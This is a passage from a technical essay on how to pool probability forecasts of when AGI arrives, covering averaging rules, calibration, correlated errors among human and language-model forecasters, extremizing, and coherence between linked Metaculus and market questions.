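If two sources give probabilities of 10% and 40%, the linear pool and the median are both 25%, because the median of two values is their mean. The odds are 0.111 and 0.667. Their geometric mean is the square root of 0.0741, or 0.272, which converts to a probability of 0.272/1.272, or 21.4%.

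The rules often agree more closely than that. The earlier estimates for the start of 2029, 32% from Metaculus and 29% from Manifold, combine to 30.5% under both rules. The rules differ more when one forecast is close to zero. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the linear pool gives about 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.01%, the linear pool still gives about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.33%.

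Whether that sensitivity is good depends on why the forecast is low. A forecaster with inside knowledge may have excellent grounds for 0.01%, and the linear pool almost discards the difference between that and 0.1%. But a careless forecaster can enter the same number. A single forecast of exactly 0%, perhaps from a survey respondent who thinks AGI is impossible, makes the geometric mean zero however confident the others are.

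The choice of averaging method can also change a decision. Suppose a safe option is worth 10 and a risky one is worth 500 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The risky option has an expected value of 25 if the event's probability is 5%, but only 5 if it is 1%. Some people prefer the linear pool here because it gives more weight to the possibility that the higher forecast is right. That argument is good when the analyst can't tell which forecaster understands the problem, but weak if the 1% figure would prove better calibrated.

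The linear pool is sometimes exactly right, as when one forecast assumes that computing power keeps growing, another assumes that it stalls, and those are the only possibilities. Weighting each forecast by the probability of its assumption then gives the overall probability of AGI, by the law of total probability.

### Averaging curves instead of single probabilities

With whole curves, an analyst can average in two directions. The linear pool averages the probabilities at each date. Averaging quantiles means averaging the dates at each probability, so that the combined median is the average of the medians and the combined lower quartile is the average of the lower quartiles:

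Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

Here Q(u) is the date by which the curve reaches probability u.

*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the two methods on a pair of bell curves. Stretched onto a calendar, its example has one source centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, and another centred on 2046 with a standard deviation of four. With equal weights, the results are:

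| Curve | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2031.3 |
| Source B | 2043.3 | 2046.0 | 2048.7 |
| Average of probabilities | 2030.0 | 2035.3 | 2046.0 |
| Average of quantiles | 2036.0 | 2038.0 | 2040.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds at each date | 2034.3 | 2035.3 | 2036.3 |

Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks, one around 2030 and one around 2046, and the middle half of the distribution spans 16 years. Averaging the quantiles produces a single bell curve around 2038, and its middle half spans only the four years from 2036 to 2040, although source A gives those years a probability of about 0.1% and source B about 6%.

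The geometric mean of odds does even worse here. The middle half of the combined forecast spans two years, less than either source's, so combining two sources that disagree by 16 years produces a more confident forecast than either. Analysts who like this rule for single probabilities should be careful about applying it date by date to curves that barely overlap.

Averaging quantiles makes more sense if the two sources have the same kind of uncertainty and differ mainly in the date they centre it on. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* shows that this method preserves the shape of the curves, so averaging two bell curves gives another bell curve. For AGI, however, two distant peaks may reflect a real disagreement about whether current methods will lead to AGI, and the average could fall on a date that neither source thinks likely.

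Quantile averaging also fails when a curve never reaches 100%. If an analyst counts the FRI experts' 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 as "never", the experts' curve stops at 80%. It then has no date for its 90% point, so the average has none either. The linear pool still works because it averages the probabilities at each date.

Market curves have a different gap, because they stop at the last contract. Weather forecasters face the same problem when one forecast ends before another. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, studied forecasts of the first hard freeze of the autumn in Norway and nearby regions. In one of their methods, hazard blending, the analyst averages the forecasts' chances that the event happens in each period, given that it hasn't happened yet. After the shorter forecast ends, the analyst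 uses the longer one alone. The result otherwise resembles a linear pool. An analyst could use the same approach to blend Kalshi's prices with Metaculus's curve up to 2031, then use Metaculus's curve alone.

### What each rule preserves and breaks

If several sources are each well calibrated but sometimes disagree, their weighted average, called a linear pool, is not well calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that the combined curve is too wide for any positive weights. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that yes-or-no forecasts also lose calibration when averaged.

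The proof uses the value of the cumulative curve on the date the event happened. For a calibrated source, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions, with a variance of 1/12. Averaging two sources' curves also averages their values, and unless those values always move together, the averages bunch towards the middle. Events then fall near the centre of the combined curve more often than they should.

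The extra width helps if the sources are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why linear pools do well in practice.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) summarises work by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), which found that averaging quantiles gives a lower variance than averaging probabilities. This is useful when the individual forecasts are calibrated, but when they are too narrow, the average can be too narrow as well. The 2023 paper proposes a compromise that averages the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal.

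Neither averaging probabilities (the linear pool) nor averaging quantiles guarantees calibration. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters. The combined forecast had an average squared error of 2.83, so a calibrated distribution would have had a variance of 2.83 on average. The variance was 4.16 for the linear pool and 3.5 for the quantile average, so both were too wide, but the quantile average was closer.

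Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Partial Information Framework* that averaging cancels some of the noise when forecasts differ through random error, but leaves out some of the forecasters' information when they differ because each forecaster knows different things. For example, if two people each reach 70% on separate evidence, their combined forecast should be higher than 70%. In tests on political forecasts and on students' guesses of people's weights from photographs, a model based on differing information beat the standard averages. Extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast away from the base rate, is a simpler correction, but it is risky when forecasters have all read the same news.

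When forecasters agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, but the linear pool generally doesn't. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of AGI by a deadline at 10% and 40%, then see news that both agree is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by the deadline as if it won't. Each should triple their odds, which raises their forecasts to 25% and 66.7%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives a probability of 44.9%, as does tripling the odds of the old pooled forecast, 21.4%. The linear pool gives 45.8% if the forecasters update before averaging, but 50% if they update their original average of 25%.

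Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only pools of the geometric type have it, and he and James Zidek discussed it in their 1986 review. *Support for geometric pooling* finds that the geometric pool fits Bayesian updating better than the linear pool does, even when forecasters start from different priors.

The property is less useful for AGI than it looks, because it requires forecasters to agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. People who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is already AGI would not multiply their odds by the same number after a new benchmark result.

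The linear pool does better at keeping forecasts for different dates consistent. Suppose source A gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 and 20% before 2029, while source B gives 40% and 50%. Both sources therefore give a 10% chance of arrival during 2028. The linear pool gives 25% and 35%, which also implies 10% for arrival during 2028. The geometric mean of odds gives 21.4% and 33.3%, which implies 11.9%, although applying it directly to the two 10% forecasts for arrival during 2028 would give 10%.

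The median resists extreme answers, including deliberate ones, but the medians for competing outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the chance of developing AGI first among three companies as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each company is 30%, so the three medians add up to 90%. Metaculus warns that this can happen in its question groups, even when only one outcome can occur.

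### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

The best comparison for AGI forecasts uses Metaculus's own data, 847 yes-or-no questions that had resolved. These are the Brier scores for three rules, with and without extra weight for recent forecasts:

| Rule | Unweighted | Weighted by recency |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |

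The geometric mean of odds scored best both times, but recency weighting made a bigger difference than the choice of rule. It improved each rule's score by 0.013 to 0.016, while the best and worst rules were 0.006 to 0.008 apart. In a later test on 330 recent questions, with recency weights, the rules ranked in the same order but scored closer together, at 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094.

Satopää and colleagues (2014) found similar results. They compared rules for combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median.

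The Metaculus data show the risk of choosing a rule by its past score. The geometric mean of the probabilities, without converting them to odds, had the best score in the table, 0.114. It pulls forecasts towards zero, and Metaculus users had been overestimating how often the answer would be Yes. The advantage disappeared when the test was repeated on newer questions.

These questions suggest that replacing stale forecasts matters more than finding the best averaging formula, though none of them resembles an AGI question that stays open for decades.

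### Choosing the weights

Weighting by track record is the most obvious improvement, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Metaculus Prediction scored only 0.001 better than the community figure on questions from 2021, and it did worse on some later questions. But on AI questions up to March 2023, it scored 0.168 against the community's 0.237 (lower is better), averaged over the time each question was open. The community's score was hardly better than answering 50% every time. This large gap rests on only a few dozen questions, none of which asked for a forecast decades ahead.

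*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that past performance becomes the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy once there is enough of it, and that psychological tests are useful before then. An analyst combining AGI forecasts has neither track records nor test results for most of the forecasters, and a good record on elections or interest rates may not predict accuracy on AGI.

Weighting platforms in proportion to their number of forecasters would make sense if everyone's errors were independent, but crowd size has had little relation to accuracy on Metaculus. Such weighting would give Metaculus, with 1,900 forecasters, 86% of the weight in a pool with Manifold's market on AGI before 2028, which had 305 traders. Across 1,374 Metaculus questions, the correlation between the number of forecasters and the Brier score was −0.08, a very slight improvement in accuracy with size. For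 33 AI questions it was +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Trading volume measures how much people were willing to stake, which a median leaves out. Even so, on questions that ran on both sites, Metaculus's community forecast has been more accurate on average than Manifold's price, although Manifold users can bet more when they are sure. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* makes the objection, fair in principle, that a random user counts as much as an expert on Metaculus because nobody can choose the size of their bet.

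Volume also builds up over a contract's life, so a high total may reflect a burst of interest a year ago. One large trader can produce much of the volume. The depth of the current order book (how much money it would take to move the price by a few cents) is a better guide to whether to give the price weight.

Equal weights avoid the errors that come from estimating weights. Cunen and colleagues tested this in simulations, fitting weights to either 1,000 past years of data or a more realistic 20. When the two sources were about equally good, every combination beat each source alone, even with 20 years of data. When one source was much better and only 20 years were available, every combination did worse than the better source. The more flexible rules, which also corrected the forecasts' bias and width, became overconfident.

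Fitted weights also depend on the rule used to combine the forecasts. Cunen and colleagues fitted weights for Torsby, Sweden, using data from 19 past autumns. The longer-range forecast received a weight of 49% under the linear pool and 79% under a rule that averages on a bell-curve scale.

There is no settled arrival of AGI from which to learn weights, so equal weights are a sensible default, but a bad source can still distort an equally weighted average. The weather results suggest that leaving out forecasts that are stale, badly defined or barely traded matters more than fine-tuning the weights of the rest.

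The choice of weights also affects the combined forecast. With forecasts of 10% and 40%, the linear pool gives 25% at equal weights, 19% if the lower forecast gets 70% of the weight, and 31% if the higher one does. With equal weights, using the geometric mean of odds instead changes the result by less than four points.

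## Correlated errors and the effective number of forecasts

Averaging improves a forecast because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one source puts AGI three years too late and another three years too early, their average is right. If both are three years too late, so is their average, and no choice of weights will fix it. The value of having five sources therefore depends on their error correlation, which is how much they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

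### Why AGI forecasts go wrong together

Some sources include the same people. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he joined FRI's forecasting panel, as he recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). An analyst who averages his article with the panel's median counts him twice. Counting one panelist twice hardly matters, but many people may forecast on both Metaculus and Manifold.

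Forecasters also see each other's figures. In August 2025, the form for Metaculus's question on weakly general AI listed the community's quartiles next to the user's own. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* quotes the Metaculus forecast in its description and resolves when the Metaculus question does. This kind of influence can make forecasts agree without making them more accurate. A 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), found that social influence had this effect on people's estimates.

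Most forecasters rely on the same evidence, such as benchmark scores and company announcements, and they can misread it in the same way. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress, so averaging the three groups would not have removed the error. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, as they were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and growth so far.

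Shared question wording can also cause correlated errors. If nobody runs one of the four tests for general AI, forecasters on Metaculus and on Manifold's copy of the question could be wrong about the resolution date for the same reason. Many forecasters now also use the same few language models for research, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

### Errors on one question and links between questions

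Error correlation between forecasts of the same event determines how much a second forecast adds to the first. It is easy to confuse with dependence between outcomes, which is a relationship between different events and exists even if there is only one forecaster.

Manifold's markets put the probability of AGI at 15% before 2028 and 29% before 2029. The first event implies the second, so the probability that both happen is 15%. Multiplying the two prices as if the events were independent would give about 4%. That mistake comes from ignoring the link between the events, and it would occur however accurate the traders were.

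A single mistaken belief can still cause errors on many questions. Todd writes that his early forecasts were too slow largely because it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that assumption would have forecast too low on mathematics, coding and revenue. His comparison is therefore good evidence that forecasters shared an error, but it is closer to one test of their judgement than to a dozen independent tests.

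### What five sources are worth

The loss from correlated errors is easy to calculate if all sources are equally accurate. Suppose n sources each forecast the year AGI arrives. Each source's errors average zero over many questions and have variance σ². Any two sources' errors have correlation ρ, and therefore covariance ρσ².

The variance of the sum of the errors is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, or nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

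Variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The denominator comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish (1965) called it the design effect. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985) used the same reasoning to study how much someone can learn from experts whose errors are correlated. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which limits how much more experts can add.

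With five sources and an error correlation of 0.8, the effective number of forecasts is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more such sources cannot raise it above 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Error correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

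The limit exists because each error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an independent part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the independent part. If each source's error has a standard deviation of five years, averaging five sources with independent errors reduces it to 2.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five sources reduces it only to 4.6 years, and averaging a thousand only to about 4.5.

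Disease forecasting has enough resolved forecasts to measure the effect. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines models that predict weekly case numbers and finds one cluster of 14 with an average error correlation of 0.86. By the formula, those 14 count as about 1.15 independent models. The combined forecast improved on a simple baseline by 34%. The paper calculates that the improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. That figure is too high because the calculation divides the typical absolute error by the number of models, while the error of an average of independent forecasts shrinks only with the square root of that number. The combined forecast would probably still fall well short of a corrected figure.

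The formula also leaves out bias, because it assumes that errors average zero. If every source tends to give a date two years too late, the average will too, however large the effective number is.

Some sources are more correlated than others, and an unusual one can be worth more than several similar ones. Suppose four sources have errors that correlate at 0.8 with each other, and a fifth is just as accurate but has errors independent of theirs. The four are worth 1.18 independent forecasts. Averaging all five equally raises the effective number to 1.7. Giving the fifth source half the weight and splitting the other half equally among the four raises it to nearly 2.2.

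Giving each group of similar sources equal weight is therefore a better default than giving each source equal weight. For AGI, an analyst might put Metaculus and the Manifold market that copies its question in one group and the AI Impacts survey in another. The grouping is a judgement, because no AGI question of this kind has resolved and nobody can calculate the correlations. If the correlation is high, its exact value matters less, since five sources are worth about 1.5 independent forecasts at a correlation of 0.6 and about 1.1 at 0.9.

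### Optimal weights and why they can be negative

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out in 1969 which weights minimise the variance of a combined forecast. For two unbiased sources whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the best weight on the first source is:

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The second source gets the remaining weight. If the two sources are equally accurate, each gets half, whatever the correlation. If they are independent but differ in accuracy, the more accurate one gets more weight and both weights are positive.

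When the errors are strongly correlated and one source is better, the weight on the worse source can be negative. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of two and three years and a correlation of 0.8. The better source then gets a weight of 124% and the worse one −24%. If the better source forecasts 2030 and the worse one 2034, the combined forecast is early 2029, which is earlier than either source's forecast.

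Both sources tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the worse one tends to be wrong by more. When the worse source gives a later date than the better one, the most likely reason is that both are too late, so the analyst should move the better forecast earlier.

The gain in this example is tiny. The standard deviation falls from 2.00 years for the better source alone to 1.95 for the optimal combination, while equal weights would raise it to 2.38. The optimal weights also depend heavily on the estimated correlation:

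| Correlation | Weight on the better source | Weight on the worse source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 124% | −24% |
| 0.9 | 164% | −64% |

If an analyst calculated a correlation of 0.8 from 20 resolved questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. The weight on the worse source could be anywhere from 11% to −78%, even if the analyst knew both standard deviations exactly. With five sources, the analyst would have to estimate ten correlations and five variances. For AGI there are no resolved questions to estimate them from, so a negative weight would be very hard to defend. Bates and Granger's more useful lesson is that a weaker source adds almost nothing if it repeats the errors of a stronger one.

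### When agreement should make a forecast more extreme

If forecasters who have seen different evidence agree, the analyst should be more confident than any of them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. They then estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin.

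Before the flip, the odds that the coin is two-headed are 1 to 1. Heads is twice as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so seeing heads raises the odds to 2 to 1, and each forecaster says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the analyst has evidence from only one flip, and the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, both flips came up heads, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the pooled forecast should be 4/5.

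Both forecasters say 2/3 whether they saw the same flip or separate flips, so the analyst can't tell from their answers which pooled forecast is right. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3, which is correct only if both saw the same flip.

The Gaussian partial-information model extends this to forecasters who share some of their evidence. It treats everything that could be known about an event as a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, which has a 50% chance before anyone sees any of the evidence. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common.

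A forecaster adds up the evidence she has seen to get a sum S. If the whole pool has variance 1, the part she hasn't seen has variance 1 − δ. The probability that the total is positive is then:

p = Φ(S / √(1 − δ))

Here Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve, which converts 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. To pool n forecasts, the analyst converts each one back to its position on the bell curve, averages the positions, multiplies the average by α and converts the result to a probability:

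α = γ × √[(1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)], where γ = n / [1 + (n − 1)λ]

γ has the same formula as the effective number of forecasts, but with the overlap in evidence λ in place of the error correlation ρ. If the forecasters share all their evidence, γ and α are both 1, and the average needs no adjustment. With less overlap, α is above 1 and pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100%.

Suppose two forecasters both say 70%, and each has seen 30% of the evidence:

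| Share of their evidence in common | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 0% | 92% |

This kind of extremizing helps only if the forecasters know different things. If both said 70% because of the same benchmark result, an analyst who assumed their evidence didn't overlap would count that result twice and report 92%.

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 123 geopolitical questions, each with forecasts from 17 to 34 superforecasters. They estimated how much the forecasters' information overlapped from the forecasts alone, on the reasoning that people with the same evidence should give similar answers and well-informed people should be further from 50%. The model had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.128 for averaging on the odds scale and 0.132 for averaging the probabilities. Only 23 of the events happened, however, so pushing low forecasts lower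 may have improved the score for reasons unrelated to the forecasters' information. The method can also treat an overconfident forecaster as a well-informed one.

Extremizing helps least when the forecasters are experts who work together. Satopää and colleagues note that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because the members are knowledgeable and have shared what they know. Most people who forecast AGI don't work together, but they read the same benchmark results and announcements, so the case for extremizing their average seems weak.

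Another problem is that the model assumes a starting probability of 50%, so extremizing always moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. Suppose instead that the base rate for an event is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 3.9, so together their evidence raises the probability to 62%. Squaring the odds, a common way to extremize, would instead lower the pooled forecast from 30% to 16%. An analyst who wants to extremize a 30% forecast of AGI before 2029 would therefore need to know the base rate, and there is no agreed base rate for AGI.

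In 2019, Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a way to separate shared from private information. In their method, called pivoting, each person gives a forecast and also predicts the average of everyone else's forecasts. Suppose everyone on a large panel has read a report that points to 2040, while their private evidence points to 2032 on average. If they weight the two equally, their average forecast is 2036. Each person knows that the others have read the report, and uses her own forecast as the best guess of what their private evidence shows. The average prediction of the others' forecasts is then halfway between 2040 and 2036, or 2038.

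The two-year gap shows that the shared report has pulled the average forecast later. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average earlier by the same two years, from 2036 to 2034. That is closer to 2032 but still later. Correcting fully would require knowing how much weight people gave the report.

The published AGI forecasts don't include predictions of other people's forecasts. FRI's panelists predict their colleagues' future verdict on AGI, but not their colleagues' current forecasts. Asking Metaculus users to predict each other's forecasts would have little value, because they can see the community's forecast.

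### Do Metaculus's two forecasts move together?

Metaculus's questions on weakly general and general AI seem a natural place to look for shared errors, since they probably have many forecasters in common. Their medians have been:

| Date read | Weakly general AI | Change | General AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | – | 31 Jul 2032 | – |
| 20 Oct 2025 | 9 May 2027 | 5 months earlier | Oct 2033 | 14 months later |
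| Nov 2025 | 10 Nov 2027 | 6 months later | Jun 2033 | 4 months earlier |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | 9 months later | Oct 2032 | 8 months earlier |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 12 months earlier | 8 Nov 2030 | 23 months earlier |

The February 2025 and 20 October 2025 forecasts may be somewhat older than the dates shown, which are when the pages were archived.

The medians moved in opposite directions three times out of four. They moved together only between July and October 2026, when both moved sharply earlier. Four pairs of changes are too few for a useful correlation. The correlation is about 0.2 with the last pair and close to −1 without it.

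Part of the movement comes from the passage of time, because early dates drop out of the forecast as months go by without AGI, which tends to move the median later. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved nine months later while about eight months passed, so the expected wait stayed at about two years. By the end of October, it had fallen to ten months. The expected wait for general AI fell from about seven and a half years in November to just over six in July and four in October.

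The medians also don't show changes in the rest of the distribution. On 30 October 2025, the quartiles for general AI were 13 October 2028 and June 2045. A year later they were 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The upper quartile fell by nearly nine years and the lower quartile by less than seven months. Most of the change came from forecasters giving less weight to very late dates.

The errors in the two medians are still unknown, because an error is the difference between a forecast and what happens, and neither event has officially happened yet. Even if the medians had always moved together, that would not show that their errors were correlated, because two excellent forecasters would also revise their forecasts together in response to the same news.

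After a new model comes out, one forecast of when AGI arrives might move from 2034 to 2031 and another from 2033 to 2030. Both move three years earlier, but if AGI arrives in the middle of 2030, the first is half a year too late and the second half a year too early. Two forecasts might instead stay at 2040, yet both would be more than nine years too late.

In the later version of their framework, Satopää and colleagues show why it can even be a good sign when forecasts move together. If forecasts are well calibrated, the covariance between two of them measures how much information the forecasters share. When one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, the covariance equals the variance of the less-informed forecast. The less-informed forecast is then redundant, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

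Metaculus's two medians are also for different events, so one may change because of news about a test that the other question doesn't include. Measuring error correlation requires many resolved questions with forecasts from the same sources. Researchers have such data for language models.

### AI forecasters as a common source of error

AI systems now forecast well enough that people have reason to rely on them. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system based on language models was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, though it also described the benchmark as relatively easy. *Telling the Future* (2026), a newsletter whose author has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that FRI reached a similar conclusion about AI agents in July 2026. Failing to detect a difference does not prove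 that AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

People underestimated these systems too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters in July 2026 gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, and in September one did. One event happening after being given a 15% chance is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, but the miss is in the same direction as the errors Todd found.

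Good results on short-term questions may not carry over to AGI. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, sees less reason to trust AI forecasters on long-term or very unusual events, and notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. AI forecasters may be particularly weak on questions that depend on one another. According to a later Astral Codex Ten post, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier.

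Alexander also asked two companies' systems how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring only if the systems reached their answers in different ways. Hindustan Times reports that such bots use the same large language models as the rest of the AI industry.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly language models' forecasting errors correlate. He gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some of the models might have seen the answers in training, but the average was 0.78 after he removed the questions where that seemed likely.

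Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts under the formula for the effective number. Spiro's estimate is 1.3. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

Some of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors arises because nobody could have predicted every outcome. Two forecasters who give 50% for every toss of a fair coin make identical errors each time, though neither could have done better. The models also saw only the question and its background text, so they lacked the same recent news. Still, much of their error was avoidable. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the Metaculus community, which could follow events as they happened, scored 0.084 on the same questions.

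Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between individuals in earlier research. That comparison is less secure because the result depends on the questions and on how researchers define an error.

Newer models would not necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among those with the same developer or base architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the others. The effect on accuracy may be larger or smaller for AGI forecasts because, unlike the legal questions, they don't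 have known answers.

These errors affect a consensus estimate even if it leaves out AI forecasts, because people consult the same models. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, according to *Telling the Future*. Metaculus has also released Autocast, a tool that can forecast almost any question (*A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*). If many Metaculus users adopt it, the number of forecasters could grow while the effective number of forecasts falls.

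Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After he allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when people had barely begun to use ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in 2026.

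Spiro thinks the models also picked up some human biases from their training text. On 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of Yes by an average of 25.0 points, and the models overestimated it by 24.9. The match could be a coincidence, because 16 questions is a small sample and the community underestimated the chance of Yes by an average of 8 points on eight later ones. If Spiro is right, though, an AI forecast that agrees with a human one may just repeat the same mistake.

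Mantic, a British start-up, gives its AI paywalled datasets that ordinary models can't easily reach, and other developers combine models from several companies, Hindustan Times reports. New data seems the more promising way to reduce correlated errors, since Spiro found high correlations even between models from different companies. Until someone has measured the errors of these newer systems, it is safer to put AI forecasters that use similar models and sources in one group and give the group a single share of the weight.

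## Finding and repairing contradictions between linked questions

Forecasts of different events can contradict each other even when each one looks reasonable. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus gave an 11.2% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI and an 89% chance that a for-profit corporation would. These add up to 100.2%, so if no developer can count as both, the forecasts contradict each other and leave no probability for universities or non-profits.

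A set of probabilities is coherent if a single list of possible futures, each with its own probability, could produce all of them. Coherence does not depend on accuracy, so an analyst can check it before any of the questions resolve.

### Rules for linked questions

An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) gives the example of a Polymarket question with 63 deadlines for a US strike on Iran. A week before the strike, the price was 20 cents for the end of February, 63 cents for the end of March and 75 cents for the end of the year. These prices rise with the deadline, as they should, and the differences between them imply a 43% chance of a first strike in March and a 12% chance of one in the rest of the year.

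An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are all for-profit corporations, and in June 2026 their combined probability on Metaculus's question about who will develop AGI first was 81.1%. The forecast that a for-profit corporation will develop it first should therefore be at least that high, and in October it was 87%.

Probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, and they must add up to exactly 100% if one of the outcomes has to happen.

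Two forecasts also limit the probability of their combination, even if nobody has forecast it. If event A has probability p and event B has probability q, the limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q)

In October 2026, Metaculus gave a 50% chance of general AI by 8 November 2030 and an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would develop AGI first. If both questions use the same definition of AGI, the chance that a corporation develops it first and does so by that date is between 37% and 50%. It is 50% if a corporation is first in every case where AGI arrives by then, and 37% if the 13% of cases where another developer is first all fall before that date. The chance that AGI arrives by that date, that a corporation develops it first, or both, is between 87% and 100%. A 55% forecast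 that a corporation develops AGI first by that date would contradict the 50% forecast that AGI arrives by then at all, but choosing a value between 37% and 50% requires a joint model of timing and developer.

### Why sensible forecasts don't fit together

Medians for competing outcomes may not add up to 100%, as in the earlier example with three companies. Averages don't have this problem if everyone answers every question. On MaxR's question about for-profit corporations, the median in December 2024 was 90% but the average was 84.7%, because some forecasters gave much lower figures.

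Averages can also be incoherent if people skip questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with two events, p and q:

| Judge | p | q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | – |
| Bob | 60% | – | 40% |
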